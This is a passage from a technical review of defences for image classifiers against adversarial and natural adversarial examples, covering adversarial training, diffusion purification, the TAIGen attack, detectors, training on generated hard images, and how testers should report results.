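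Real photographs gave a similar result. ObjectNet contains pictures of household objects that workers took in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate in general, so the researchers divided each network's ObjectNet accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy, and found that this ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training barely changed the equivalent ratio for photographs with added blur or noise, which damage both object and background. ObjectNet changes the viewpoint as well as the background, so backgrounds may not account for the whole effect.

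A shortcut can also raise robust accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 training and test images in the same way, so that a reddish or greenish cast usually matched the class, then trained networks normally. When the tint was a more reliable clue, the networks were more accurate under attack, and this gain was up to four times the gain on clean images. A network can therefore do well under a standard attack on an ordinary test set by relying on a shortcut that would fail if the background or colour changed.

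Training on adversarial examples doesn't always have this drawback. In tests by Li and colleagues, for example, AdvProp improved EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on ImageNet-A.

### Purification

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans each image before classification. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, describe the basic procedure, which works as follows:

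1. Add random noise to the incoming image, up to a chosen level $t$.
2. Use a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step.
3. Classify the result.

If the incoming image is $x+\delta$, the noisy version is

$$x_t = \alpha_t\,(x + \delta) + \beta_t\,\epsilon$$

Diffusion models usually scale pixel values from −1 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.063. With $\alpha_t = 0.95$ and $\beta_t = 0.31$, the attacker's pattern shrinks to 0.06 per value, and the noise is typically five times as large.

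The noise hides the pattern but doesn't cancel it, because the attacker's changes still all push the classifier's output in the same direction, as in the linear example. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the second step, in which the diffusion model redraws fine detail to look like that of real images. There must be enough noise to keep the pattern from remaining after this step, but not so much that it destroys the picture's content.

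Some purifiers start from pure noise instead and use the incoming image only as a guide. This keeps the attacker's pattern out of the starting point, but it requires a gradient computation at every step and is slow.

For a natural adversarial example, the perturbation δ is zero. The photograph is already realistic, so a diffusion purifier that works perfectly has nothing to repair. It should return the same candle in the same setting, and the classifier should make the same mistake. If the purifier changes the classifier's answer, it has probably altered something visible, and such a change could just as easily turn a right answer into a wrong one.

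Dai and colleagues write that existing purifiers do poorly against images made with generative models. Their own defence blurs the image slightly and then restores the detail with a diffusion model. They report better results than earlier purifiers on both generated and perturbed images. The defence relies on both kinds of image lying close to the boundary between classes, where a small change to the pixels can restore the right answer. Changes that small do correct many perturbed images. The classifier got 38% of AutoAttack's images right after the researchers merely converted the colour values back to whole numbers.

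Some generated images may be equally fragile, since Collins and colleagues found that plain steering often produces a normal picture with a small perturbation hidden in it. But a natural error needn't be close to a decision boundary. For example, the network labelled the candle "jack-o'-lantern" with almost 100% confidence.

### A diffusion attack against purification

An attack can also use a diffusion model to make perturbations that survive purification better. *TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to a photograph and then denoises it. During a short run of 3 to 20 steps, it changes the partly denoised image at each step, using a gradient attack with momentum on a surrogate model. It uses Grad-CAM and the diffusion model's attention maps to decide which regions to change in each colour channel.

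On CIFAR-10, DiffPure, a purifier that follows the three steps above, left the classifier with an accuracy of 65.1% against TAIGen, 70.6% against AutoAttack and 81.7% against Square. TAIGen was the strongest of the six attacks compared, but the classifier still got about two thirds of TAIGen's images right.

The lead over AutoAttack is uncertain. Roy and colleagues took the other attacks' figures from earlier papers and give the budget for this test as 8/255 in one place and 4/255 in another. Purification also uses random noise, so a thorough test would adapt the attack to the purifier and average gradients over many draws of the noise.

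A faster version of TAIGen stops as soon as the image fools the classifier. Without a purifier, stopping early raised the success rate from 63.6% to 97.5% on one CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. But Roy and colleagues report that the resulting images are easier to purify, as we would expect if purification works best on images that have only just crossed the decision boundary.

Roy and colleagues also tested adversarial training on ImageNet. With a budget of 4/255, TAIGen succeeded on 96.1% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 and on 49% to 57% against four adversarially trained networks. Those four networks misclassified about a third of unaltered photographs. If the success rates include such photographs, the attack added only about 20 percentage points.

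Neither test provides much evidence about natural adversarial examples, because TAIGen's images are photographs perturbed within a budget, even though it uses a diffusion model to make them. A direct test would be to purify the ImageNet-A images and count how many errors disappear, then purify ordinary photographs and count how many new errors the purifier causes.

### Detection

A detector is meant to recognise adversarial examples so that the system can reject them. In *Exploring Robustness Connection Between Artificial and Natural Adversarial Examples*, Agarwal, Ratha and colleagues (2022) tested whether a detector for perturbed images also catches natural errors. They collected 3,000 clean ImageNet photographs and 3,000 adversarial images of each of eight kinds. Some kinds were made with attacks such as FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision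 boundary. Others were photographs from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-A-Plus.

Each detector was a pretrained image network with new final layers, trained to separate clean images from one kind of adversarial image. The next table shows how well the detectors worked on other kinds, averaged over five network designs. The measure is AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random adversarial image higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

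| Trained on | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-A-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | 89% | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| PGD | 98% | – | 66% | 69% | 62% |
| ImageNet-A | 59% | 54% | 56% | – | 94% |

A detector trained on PGD images recognises FGSM images almost perfectly but is much less reliable on natural adversarial examples, probably because it has learned to spot traces of added noise, which natural photographs lack. Detectors trained on ImageNet-A, in turn, do little better than guessing on PGD images. The DeepFool column shows that small perturbations can escape a detector trained on larger ones.

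However, natural errors aren't always harder to detect. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a detector on both natural sets, it averaged 90.1% accuracy on them. When they trained and tested a detector on the same kind of image, DeepFool's images were the hardest of the eight kinds to detect.

It is less clear what the natural-error detectors had learned. The clean photographs were ImageNet's own test images and covered up to 1,000 classes, while the ImageNet-A photographs came from other websites and covered only 200. A detector could score well by recognising the style of a wildlife website, or by flagging every photograph of a dragonfly. The 94% for ImageNet-A-Plus is also weak evidence of generalisation, because Li and colleagues made that set from ImageNet-A's photographs, often by cropping them. A better control would use photographs that the classifier gets right, taken from the same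 classes and websites. If the detector flagged those too, it would be recognising their source rather than the classifier's mistakes.

### Training against a generator

If a defence misses natural adversarial examples because it never trained on them, an obvious remedy is to train on them. Dunn and colleagues tried this with handwritten digits. In each round, they retrained their generator to fool the current classifier, added 80,000 of the generated images to the training data, and trained the classifier until it labelled nearly all of them correctly.

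The classifier learned each batch but didn't become hard to fool. When the generator adapted again, its success rate climbed back above 80%, even after about 30 rounds and more than two million generated images. The same kind of training quickly stopped the earlier attack by Song, Kushman and colleagues, which searches a fixed generator. A generator that adapts can move on to new kinds of error after the classifier has learned the old ones.

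These success rates include badly drawn digits, which probably make up a larger share of the apparent errors as the classifier improves. The true success rate after 30 rounds could therefore be well below 80%. Badly drawn digits also add wrong labels to the training data.

### Training on hard images

Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, provide some evidence on the separate question of whether generated images help with natural errors that the generator didn't produce. They trained a vision transformer, ViT-B, entirely on images from a diffusion model. Whenever its accuracy on real photographs stopped improving, they generated new images that were hard for the current classifier, added them to the training set and continued training.

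Here "hard" means that the classifier is uncertain. The method steers the diffusion model towards images with high entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, while a 99–1 prediction has an entropy of 0.06 whether it is right or wrong. The method therefore finds borderline cases but not confident errors such as the candle.

The table compares accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-A, which none of the generated training sets included. The ordinary generated images come from earlier work by another group.

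| Training images | Number | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generated | 2 million | 50.0% | 6.6% |
| Ordinary generated | 64 million | 54.0% | 9.4% |
| Hard generated | 9.1 million | 55.1% | 13.4% |
| Real photographs | 1.3 million | 82.6% | 29.4% |

Training on hard generated images raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by 4 points and on clean photographs by about 1 point compared with training on 64 million ordinary generated images, and it used a seventh as many images. In a version with 100 classes, accuracy rose by 8.8 points on ImageNet-A and 1 point on clean photographs. Some of this could come from other differences in how the two groups trained their networks. But clean accuracy hardly changed, so the gains on ImageNet-A are more than a side effect of a better classifier overall.

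Training on real photographs still worked far better on both tests. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues used real images only to check progress during training, so their results don't establish what hard images would add to a classifier trained on real photographs. Their main tests also don't include PGD or any other standard attack.

Training on harder images helps only up to a point. In a test with 100 classes, accuracy rose as the researchers selected more uncertain images, then fell when the images were too uncertain, probably because they included harmful outliers. Difficulty also changed during training, and the classifier had made fewer mistakes on many of the images earlier in training than when the researchers added them. A fixed collection of hard images therefore goes out of date, which may be one reason fine-tuning on most of ImageNet-A helped so little on the rest.

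*CNS-Bench* (2025) also found that training on generated images can help with unusual real ones. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on generated images with changes such as different weather or styles raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, by more than 10%. But gains on ImageNet-R needn't carry over to ImageNet-A. The network trained on hard generated images beat the one trained on real photographs by 12.6 points on ImageNet-R but trailed it by 16 points on ImageNet-A.

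Diffusion models can also improve resistance to standard attacks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds a diffusion model's internal features to adversarial training on generated images. For a ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 54.3% to 56.4% and clean accuracy from 74.4% to 76.3%. Generated data can thus help against either problem, but accuracy under AutoAttack doesn't measure whether the network makes fewer natural errors.

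### What a tester should report

Robustness to one kind of input may not carry over to another, which is the main objection to judging a defence by one kind of test. Gulshad and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, found that adversarial training improved accuracy under attack but lowered it on clean images and images with natural changes. *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) called it an open problem whether either kind of robustness helps with the other. It cites evidence on both sides: adversarial training can reduce a network's reliance on texture, but its benefits didn't extend to shifted and rotated images.

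A tester should report the same network's accuracy with and without the defence on clean images, under a strong white-box attack, and on natural adversarial examples whose labels people have checked. If the defence is a purifier, the white-box attack should target the purifier and the network together. Otherwise the test measures only how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

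Accuracy on natural examples needs to be compared with clean accuracy. In tests by Moayeri and colleagues, adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 75.8% to 63.9%. If its accuracy on a set of natural examples also fell, say from 30% to 25%, the ratio of the two accuracies would hardly change, from 0.40 to 0.39. The defence would have made the network worse in general without making it especially vulnerable to natural errors.

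ImageNet-A was filtered using a ResNet-50 and is hardest for that design, so a defended ResNet-50 could score higher simply because it makes different mistakes. It would be fairer to filter new photographs with a third network, or to filter a separate set against each of the defended and undefended networks and compare how many photographs remain. An evaluation of a detector should also include the false-alarm rate on correctly classified photographs from the same sources, because a detector that catches 90% of natural errors is of little use if it also rejects most of the photographs the classifier gets right.
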